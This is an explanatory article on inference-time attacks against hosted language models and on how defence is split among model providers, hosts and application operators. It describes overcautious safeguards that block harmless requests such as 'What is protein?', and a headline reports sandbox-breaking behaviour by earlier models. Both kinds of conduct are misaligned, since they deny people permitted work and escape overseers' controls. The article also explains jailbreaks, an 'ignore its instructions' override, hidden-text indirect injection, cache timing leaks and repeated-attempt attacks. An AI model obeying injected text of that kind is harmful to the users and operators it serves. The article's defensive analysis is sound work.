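# Inference-time attacks on deployed language models, and how the defence is divided between model providers and application operators

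## How a hosted language model answers a request, and who runs each part

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation it produces, and these stay fixed while the model is in use. Running a large model requires expensive specialised chips, so most organisations pay to use a model that another company runs. Their software sends text to that company over the internet and receives the model's answer. Many customer assistants, document search services and coding tools work this way.

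An inference-time attack targets a trained model while it is answering requests (running a trained model is called inference). The attacker may be a customer typing into a chat box, another customer of the same servers, a thief with a stolen account key, or someone who has never opened the application but has published a web page that the model will later read.

Four parties share the work of answering a request, and therefore of defending against attacks. The model provider trains the model and decides how it behaves. The hosting platform runs it on its servers for customers. The operator builds or runs an application on the hosted model, and the end user uses that application. One company can hold several of these roles, but usually none controls the whole process. For example, a provider can train a model to resist hostile text, but a shop that cannot change the model's weights still decides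 whether to connect it to a tool that pays unlimited refunds.

The model is also only one component of a deployed system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to such systems, includes the user interface, databases, and input and output processing as components, and treats a weakness in any of them as a weakness of the whole system. The review describes one case that had little to do with language, in which ChatGPT exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details because of problems in open-source software it relied on.

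### The path of one request

Take a furniture shop with a support assistant on its website. A customer logs in and asks whether she can still return a lamp.

Her message goes first to the shop's own software, which builds a much longer text around it. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions in ordinary language, such as "answer briefly" and "discuss only orders and products". The software then searches the shop's files for passages about returns and adds them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It also adds the earlier turns of the conversation and descriptions of the tools the model may call, here an order lookup and a refund.

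The shop sends this bundle to the hosting platform through an API (application programming interface, a documented way for one program to call another), together with a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The platform checks the key and the account's limits, then queues the request. Because the key identifies the shop and not the customer, the platform sees all the shop's customers as one account unless the shop passes on a label for each of them.

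Next the platform's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes the shop's instructions, the returns policy and the customer's question as a single sequence of tokens, and the maximum length it can handle at once is called the context window. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the hijacking of AI agents to this merging of trusted instructions with outside data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, compares the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the data separately from the command, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Markers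 show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and providers train their models to respect them, but the markers are part of the same sequence and can't enforce the separation.

To use its chips efficiently, the platform processes many requests at the same time, which is called batching. Because the shop's system prompt is the same every time, the platform can also store the intermediate results of processing it in a prompt cache and reuse them. This makes the answer start sooner, but the difference in speed can leak what other customers have sent.

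The model then writes its answer token by token. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At common settings, the model can refuse a request one time and answer the same request the next.

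Safeguard classifiers, which are separate filters that look for prohibited content, may inspect the request before the model receives it or the answer before the user does. They can also change which model answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a triggered classifier can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, 23% of runs fell back to the older model. In a separate coding test, the older model served about 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Every successful attack in that test came through the older model, and none came through the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An operator can therefore choose and test one model but have a different one answer the requests that classifiers flag.

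Sometimes the model outputs a tool call instead of prose, such as a structured request to look up order 4471. The model cannot carry out the request itself. The shop's software reads it, checks whether to allow it, runs the lookup, adds the result to the sequence and sends everything back to the model. Some platforms also run their own tools, such as web search. An agent is a system that repeats this loop many times to complete a task, and each result adds more outside text to the sequence. The shop's software also handles the final answer. Showing it as plain text is fairly safe, but Vassilev and colleagues warn about applications that turn output into part of a web page, or into a command that runs without a human checking it.

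### Four forms of delivery

Who controls each of these steps depends on how an organisation accesses the model. It can buy a finished application, such as a ChatGPT subscription for its staff. It can build its own application on the model provider's API. It can use the same model through another company's cloud platform, as Amazon Bedrock customers do with Claude. Or it can download weights released by a provider and run the model itself.

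| Part of the path | Finished application | Provider's API | Another company's cloud | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and refusal training | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider until release; after that the operator can alter them |
| Key checks, queue, caches, chips | Model provider | Model provider | Cloud company | Operator |
| Safeguard classifiers | Model provider | Model provider; the operator can add more | Cloud company, model provider or both, by agreement; the operator can add more | Operator, if anyone |
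| System prompt and retrieved documents | Model provider writes the prompt; the customer chooses which files to connect | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Carrying out tool calls | Model provider, within permissions that the customer grants | Operator, except for tools the platform runs | Operator, except for tools the platform runs | Operator |
| End users' accounts | Model provider and the customer's administrator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

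In the first column, the provider is also the host and the operator, so the buyer decides little beyond who gets a login and which mailboxes and folders the application may open. Those decisions still determine what a successful attack can reach. If another firm sells the finished application, that firm is the operator. The third column is the hardest to work out from outside because two companies run the service behind one endpoint, and an operator may need the contract to learn which of them runs a given filter. The shared-responsibility documents used in the next sections sort duties by form of delivery for much the same reason.

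When a model's weights are downloaded, the provider's influence over that copy ends at training. Vassilev and colleagues list "model control" among an attacker's possible capabilities, and an attacker who has it can train the model further to remove its refusals. Released weights also matter to operators of hosted models, because an attacker can search for effective wording on a downloaded model, where nobody counts the attempts, and then try it on a hosted one. Vassilev and colleagues note that some such attacks transfer.

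### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A training-time attack interferes with the data or the process that produces the weights. For instance, many training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace what they serve. An inference-time attack leaves the weights alone and works through what the running system receives. The category depends on when the interference happens, so a trigger phrase planted in training data is a training-time attack even if nobody types it for a year. The word "poisoning" doesn't distinguish the two kinds of attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that people use it for training data, retrieved documents and stored memories. A false page slipped into the furniture shop's returns policy changes no weights, so it is an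 inference-time attack.

A jailbreak is user input meant to make the model produce something its provider trained it to refuse. For example, a provider might train its model not to print the full lyrics of copyrighted songs. A user then asks the model to play a grandmother singing one of those songs at bedtime, and the model prints the full lyrics.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. It is direct when the user types it. For example, if a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a limerick, and it does, the injection has worked, even though the limerick breaks only the shop's rules and not the model provider's.

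An indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, web page or tool result. For example, a lamp maker's product page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to end its answer with the word "pineapple". When a customer asks the assistant to compare lamps, it fetches the page and ends its comparison with "pineapple". The customer did nothing wrong and may never learn where the word came from. Anthropic explains the danger with a similar case, in which an email contains an instruction to forward a month of internal messages.

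Published papers don't apply these definitions consistently. Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one, and Moia and colleagues note that people often use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is still useful for defence, because a provider can know in advance what it wants its model to refuse everywhere, but only the operator knows which other tasks, such as writing limericks, its assistant should not do.

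### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

Attack success rate is the usual measure of how well a defence works, but the term has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets (such as prohibited requests or test scenarios) on which at least one attempt succeeds within a stated number of tries. The same experiment can give a low rate by the first measure and a high rate by the second.

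If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. So

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and five hundred give more than 99%. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 is therefore weak protection against anyone who can make hundreds of attempts.

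Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to answer it, without any clever wording. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small open-weight model, with no jailbreak applied. When they asked each request once, no answer counted as a success. They then collected 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of the program they used to run the model, and an AI judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. The success rate always depends on how success is judged. A cruder test, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 100%, but that figure is inflated because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject. The AI judge's accuracy is also unproven.

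The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real targets differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose that attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts about 10% of the scenarios have been breached, whereas the formula predicts 63%. Published tests also show success rates rising more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts (the formula predicts 38%) and 63% within a hundred (the formula predicts 99%). For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 3.1% for one attempt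 and 20.0% within fifteen, where the formula predicts 38%.

Anthropic reports that an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a desktop computer. The attacker succeeded in 3.57% of attempts when the model ran without its step-by-step reasoning. These successes, about 100 in total, all fell in four scenarios, and the attacker never succeeded in the other ten. Had the successes been spread evenly, practically every scenario would have been broken. For an operator, this means that most tasks may be safer than the average suggests, while a few are much less safe.

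If each attempt on a single prompt has the same probability p of succeeding, the chance that every attempt so far has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreak experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate across many prompts falls only as a power of that number. Once most prompts have been jailbroken, this quantity is roughly the fraction that have not, so each doubling of attempts cuts that fraction by a constant factor, and the hardest prompts take many attempts to jailbreak.

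An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the next attempt also breaks the independence assumption. Their p rises as they go, so the formula gives too low a result if it uses the starting value. Better preparation also raises p. When the security firm Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, its success rate against Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%, with reasoning on and the extra injection filters off. Anthropic considers that attacker's advantage unrealistic because it had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Still, the model was the same in both runs, so a published success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model.

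Defenders can partly limit K, the number of attempts, because repeated attempts from one account make it more likely that someone will notice and close the account. Closing accounts helps much less against indirect injection, where the attempts need not come from an account or reach the same victim. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant that summarises the email has a 1% chance of obeying it, ten will obey on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

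## Listing the attacks and deciding who can stop each one

To find the gaps in its defences, an operator needs a list of the attacks it might face and needs to know whether the fix for each one belongs in its own software or somebody else's. Two published classifications supply most of the list. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and controls, and a 2026 paper by Keifer Lee sorts them by where they enter the provider's systems.

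### Sorting by attacker and by point of entry

Vassilev and colleagues give an attacker of a generative AI system four possible goals:

- Availability breakdown: stopping other people from getting timely and consistent answers.
- Integrity violation: making the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it is meant to produce.
- Privacy compromise: obtaining restricted information, such as the model's weights, its training data or the documents it can read.
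- Misuse enablement: getting round the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output, as a jailbreak does.

An attacker can use the same technique for several goals. An instruction hidden in an email might make an assistant misreport the email (integrity), forward the inbox to a stranger (privacy) or start a long, pointless task before every answer (availability). An operator that tests only whether injected text can change a summary has not tested for the privacy and availability attacks.

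The taxonomy also sorts attacks by stage, training or deployment, and by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data can poison it, and one who controls the model can change its weights. Query access lets the attacker send requests, while resource control lets them alter something the model will read, such as a web page. Inference-time attacks on a hosted model mostly use query access or resource control. Some interfaces return the probabilities of candidate tokens as well as text, which gives an attacker with query access more information.

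These categories describe attackers, so they don't show who should respond. A paying customer and a thief with a stolen key both have query access, but replacing the key helps stop only the thief.

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, takes the position of an invented model provider, Five Elements Inc., and ties each attack to a stage of the provider's work. In condensed form:

| Stage | Attacks that enter here | Defences available once the model is running |
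|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned documents | None |
| Training | Hidden triggers, faulty safety training | None |
| Deployment | Compromised software components | Signed software, lists of components, reproducible builds |
| Serving infrastructure | Leaks between customers, stolen credentials | Separating customers, replacing keys, rate limits |
| Single request | Prompt injections, jailbreaks | Filters before and after the model |
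| User session | Mass querying to copy the model, flooding, misuse of agents | Monitoring of behaviour, with gradually stricter restrictions |

The entry in the first two rows is "none" because correcting the weights takes an expensive retraining run. Lee therefore argues for defending at the serving stages, where a rate limit works the same way for any model and the platform has "full visibility" of what happens.

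That last claim is too strong when people reach the model through someone else's application. All of a furniture shop's traffic may reach the platform under one account, and the platform does not have access to the shop's order database. Lee's stages also cover only the provider's service, not the shop's software that pays a refund or puts the model's answer on a web page.

### An inventory for an application on a hosted model

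The table below adds the operator's side and puts the defenders in the last two columns. "Host" is short for the hosting platform.

| Attack | Where it enters | What it harms | Who can see it happening | Who can change the part it exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | User's message | People whom the prohibited answer helps someone to hurt | Whoever runs the classifiers; operator, in its logs | Provider |
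| Direct prompt injection | User's message | Operator's rules, data and money | Operator; host sees the text | Provider (which instructions the model follows); operator (what the model can reach) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Document, web page, email or tool result | End user or operator | Operator; host sees the text; end user often sees nothing | Provider and operator, as for direct injection |
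| False document or false stored memory | Operator's files or the assistant's memory | Accuracy of answers | Operator | Operator |
| Extraction of the system prompt or retrieved records | User's message | Confidential instructions and data | Operator, by comparing answers with the prompt | Operator (what it puts in the prompt); provider (how readily the model repeats it) |
| Hostile output | Model's answer, when other software runs or displays it | Operator's website, databases and users | Operator | Operator |
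| Unauthorised tool call | Model's request to a tool | Money, records, outgoing messages | Operator; host for tools it runs | Operator; host for tools it runs |
| Timing attack on a shared prompt cache | Another customer's requests | Privacy of prompts | Host | Host |
| Other leaks between customers, such as through scheduling | Another customer's requests | Privacy of prompts | Host | Host |
| Tampering with serving software | Host's servers or its suppliers | All prompts and answers that pass through | Host | Host |
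| Model extraction | Specially built queries | Provider's secret parameters | Provider and host | Provider and host (what the interface reveals) |
| Distillation | Mass queries, often from many accounts | Provider's investment | Host, by comparing accounts | Provider and host |
| Stolen API key | Operator's code or computers | Operator's bill | Operator, on its bill; host, in its traffic | Operator (storing and replacing keys); host (limits and cancellation) |
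| Costly requests | Message or document that sets off long work | Operator's bill, other customers' waiting time | Operator, per user; host, per account | Operator and host, through limits |

The fourth column lists who could see each attack, but that party may still fail to notice it. Sometimes it must first turn on a feature such as logging. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) explains that Google's Vertex AI platform does not log prompts or responses by default, apart from configurable abuse monitoring. An operator that keeps no logs of its own and never turns on the platform's may have nothing to examine after an attack.

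Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of its Secure AI Framework, is a similar inventory that shows where each risk enters a system and where someone can reduce it. Google assigns each risk to the "Model Creator", the "Model Consumer" or both, according to who can put the relevant controls in place. Because Google uses only these two roles, a cloud company that serves another firm's model has no label of its own, although the defences in several rows above depend on that company alone.

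### Four questions for placing a defence

Four questions help divide the work where the last two columns name more than one party. They are a synthesis of the arguments in this literature, not an established rule, and they can give conflicting answers.

1. Who can observe the attack?
2. Who controls the component that it exploits?
3. Does one fix protect every customer?
4. Who knows what the application is for, and so what counts as misuse?

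The host is better placed to spot an attack when the evidence is spread over many accounts, and the operator is better placed when it lies in a customer's own history. For example, only the shop can see that a person demanding a refund for a lamp never bought one. A longer record also helps. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that investigators can judge an account with hundreds of queries much more easily than a model can judge a single query.

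The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, recommends addressing guidance to each party according to the layers it directly controls. This rules out many ways of dividing the defence. For example, a contract can make an operator responsible for the privacy of its prompts, but the operator still cannot repair the host's cache.

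The third question usually favours the provider or the host. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a weakness in a foundation model (a general model that many applications build on) can affect a wide range of those applications. Repairing it once is likely to take less work than asking thousands of operators to work around it. However, any side effects of the repair also reach the applications that share the model. If a provider trains its model to refuse questions about picking locks, the model will also refuse a locksmith's trainees.

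A model's input often doesn't show what its output will be used for. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. Whether it is phishing or ordinary office mail depends on the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say the argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejects any blanket rule and argues for deciding case by case where to intervene. The inventory supports the reply because it lists the provider for some attacks and not for others.

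*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring systems, shows that whether an instruction is an attack can depend on who sent it, which the text alone doesn't establish. An instruction to overlook a required qualification and shortlist a candidate is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator, but a permitted exception if it comes from an administrator whose identity the application has checked. Always refusing would block the legitimate exceptions, while always complying would let anyone make them. The study's solution is for the application to tell the model who has logged in, using information kept separate from anything a person typed.

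### Two easy cases and a hard one

Stopping attacks on a shared prompt cache is entirely the host's responsibility. These attacks measure how quickly answers begin, and *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes two that reconstruct other users' prompts without inside access to the system. The host creates the weakness by sharing the cache to make its service faster. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) accordingly builds its defence into the serving system, where one change protects all users, whatever application they are using.

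Controlling permission to issue refunds is just as clearly the operator's job. The shop's software carries out the payment, the shop holds the order records, and returns policies can differ between shops. Google lists application access management, the control that limits who may do what, as a task for model consumers alone. As in the hiring example, a customer who types "I am the manager" should get nothing that her login doesn't already allow.

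Both the model provider and the application operator can help defend against prompt injection. Suppose a shop's assistant reads a supplier's product page with hidden text telling it to refund the customer's last order. The company hosting the model may notice the same text in requests from many shops, while this shop can notice that nobody asked for a refund. The provider can train the model to be less likely to obey text in a web page, which would protect every shop at once. The shop controls whether a refund requested by the model is actually paid. The provider can't train the model to ignore all instructions in documents, because a customer may want help following the assembly instructions for a wardrobe, and only the application's context shows which instructions the model should follow.

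The sensible division is to give each side the part it can change. As a rough guide,

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success.

The provider can lower the success rate, and the operator can lower the loss per success. With 1,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and refunds of up to $200, the shop can expect to lose at most $2,000. Halving either the success rate or the refund limit halves that figure. If an attacker finds wording that works every time, however, only the refund limit still reduces the loss. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that an injection that does little in a tightly restricted agent could expose data or change systems when the agent has broad access.

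An operator should also not treat the provider's defences as a substitute for its own. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines applications that turn a model's output into database commands. Newer models often refuse to write plainly destructive commands, but the refusal depends on the model, the provider, the surrounding prompt and the wording of the attack, so the paper advises against treating it as a guarantee. An operator that removes its own check because the model refused such commands in testing could lose the protection when the model changes.

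Companies do not always agree on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) argues that responses to reported flaws in AI systems show that it is unclear who must fix them. It compares this with the early years of cloud computing, when customers and cloud companies were unsure who was responsible for a breach. The eventual answer was that both were.

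### When the party that can fix a fault does not pay for it

The main objection to all four questions is that they help identify who could stop an attack, but not who has a reason to. The host can close a leak in its cache, but the leaked text belongs to its customers' customers, and closing the leak may slow the service. A successful jailbreak may mostly hurt people who have no contract with anyone involved. The provider has a strong reason to stop distillation, however, because it loses its own investment. Lee lists the consequence of missing a distillation attack as a competitor shipping the copied capability.

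Security work can also end up with whoever is least able to refuse it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model, by giving it ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a regulator puts the duty on one party. In the simplest version of their model, a provider builds a product with safety level p, and an operator then raises it to a final level s. Revenue is r for each unit of final safety, and the provider keeps a share δ of it. Costs rise with the square of the safety each party adds:

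provider's profit = δrs − c₀p²

operator's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − p)²

Suppose r is 4, the parties split revenue equally, and both cost factors, c₀ and c₁, are 1. With no regulation, each party does best by adding one unit of safety, so final safety is 2 and each earns 3. Now suppose a regulator requires the operator alone to ensure final safety of at least 1.6, which the product already exceeds. The provider can then add nothing, knowing that the operator must make up the difference. The provider's profit rises to 3.2, the operator's falls to 0.64, and final safety drops from 2 to 1.6.

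Imposing duties on both parties can reverse the result. If the provider must supply at least 1.1 and the operator must reach 2.3, safety rises to 2.3, and the provider earns 3.39 and the operator 3.16, both more than with no rule. Without a rule, each holds back because it pays the full cost of its own effort but keeps only half of the revenue. The two requirements commit them to doing more together.

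This result is theoretical. It assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product, which is doubtful when they can't see the weakness. It also assumes that the operator can make up for what the provider leaves out. That is false for the shared cache, which the shop can't fix however much it spends. It is closer to true for prompt injection, because tighter limits on tools can partly compensate for a model that follows injected instructions. A contract or rule that makes operators responsible for every prompt injection could therefore give providers a reason to train less against it.

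For prompt injection, both providers and operators need their own duties. When only the host or the provider can fix a fault, that party has to bear some of the loss, through liability, contract terms or lost customers. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the "least cost avoider" principle, which places liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, though they think this alone would not be enough. Another option is to make the operator's share of the defence easier. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* calls for ready-made sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can touch, which a developer could add with a simple API call and no expertise in prompt injection.

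## Blocking prohibited requests: refusal training and safeguard classifiers

Model providers are mainly responsible for defending against jailbreaks, and they use several layers of defence. They train the model to refuse prohibited requests, and they filter requests and answers with separate classifiers. They also monitor the model's internal state as it writes and review conversations afterwards. A later layer can catch a request that gets past an earlier one, but every layer adds computation, delay or wrongly refused requests.

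### Refusal training

A newly trained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. The provider then trains it further, using examples of good answers and a reward model, which is a program that scores the model's trial answers. Refusals of prohibited requests score well, so the model becomes more likely to refuse. This work continues after release. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, when the safeguards team finds harmful outputs, it can work with the training teams to change the reward models, or adjust the system prompts of deployed models.

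Refusal training adds no delay when the model answers, since the weights have to run anyway. Its drawback in deployment is that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests, though this is now rare. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without its classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, a system prompt with safety instructions raised the rate of harmless responses to 99.53%, and the model refused 0.34% of the harmless prompts.

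The system prompt cut failures from 5.33% to 0.47%. An operator building on the API doesn't get that prompt, so it starts from the higher failure rate unless it writes its own safety instructions. However, the grading was strict, and many of the failures discouraged the harmful act but still gave some practical detail.

These prompts were plain requests, and jailbreaks are much harder to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refusal training, on jailbreaks that had worked on a model without it. Claude refused 14%. That model is old, but newer models' refusals still weaken over long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

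### Training a classifier from written rules

Because a safeguard classifier only has to label text, its developers can train it just for that and retrain it without changing the main model. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules covering both permitted and prohibited content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but prohibit purifying restricted chemicals. Without the rules on permitted content, the classifier would block too many harmless questions about chemistry.

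The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to help but not to refuse, writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases this text and applies known jailbreak styles to it, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same meaning in many forms.
3. Another helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks.
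4. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text and trains a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data.

The 2025 system uses two classifiers. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. Most chat applications show an answer as it appears, a practice known as streaming, and holding back the whole answer for a check would make every user wait. The output classifier therefore estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If z is its raw score at a token, and σ is a function that converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1, the estimate after token t is

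p(t) = the highest value of σ(z) at any token up to t.

When p(t) exceeds a threshold, the platform stops the answer. The formula uses the highest value because the platform cannot take back text the user has already read. Training on the highest value from the start can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues begin with each token's own score and gradually shift to the highest value.

### Testing the 2025 classifiers

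The tests looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that these matter most when the subject is weapons, because a novice needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong.

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults, through HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against key facts from an unguarded model's answers. To pass, an answer had to score at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is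 more feedback than a real attacker would get.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, and none answered all ten. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, the best tester answered six questions across all their reports combined.

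Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defences, and the classifiers stopped far more of them than refusal training did. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even against the helpful-only model, probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers.

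The prototype that withstood all this was unusable because it refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on rules about chemical weapons, with more permitted categories and new thresholds. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a larger rise for chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. The researchers ran only automated tests on this version, however, so the evidence that people could not break the classifiers and the evidence that customers could tolerate them come from different systems.

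### Reading the model's internal state

An answer can look harmful only when read with the question that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the question together with the answer as it is generated. This classifier was harder to jailbreak than the earlier pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run.

Checking in two stages offset the extra computing that safeguard classifiers required. The first check uses little computing and screens every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. A false alarm in the first check uses a little extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the provider can make that check very sensitive.

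The cheapest check they found is a linear probe. To produce each token, a model computes many internal numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm at token t = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) is the list of activations at that token, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. For one model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger a false alarm.

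In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the system alongside real traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have been refused.

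The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
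| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

If the earlier pair added about 24% to the compute needed for an answer, as in the 2025 tests, the new system adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier pair's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and payments also changed between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts working outside the bounty found some for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

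Other providers also filter in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems first run a fast check for sensitive topics, such as biology, and run a more compute-intensive classifier only when that check detects one.

### The price of a wide safety margin

A refusal rate of 0.05% applies to one set of rules about weapons of mass destruction. Rates rise when the rules cover work that many people do for good reasons. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. They should allow many low-risk requests and all benign ones, such as debugging. A prompt for penetration testing can look identical to one for a real break-in, and the classifier can't determine who has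 permission.

Anthropic therefore sets a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless to catch more that are harmful. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. A session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%. Some of the blocks were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model.

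Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it removed were probably unnecessary.

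These filters will seldom affect a furniture shop, but they will affect a biology tutor or a security firm. Operators in fields like these should test their typical requests on the service before choosing a model. They can also apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic offers to organisations it has vetted.

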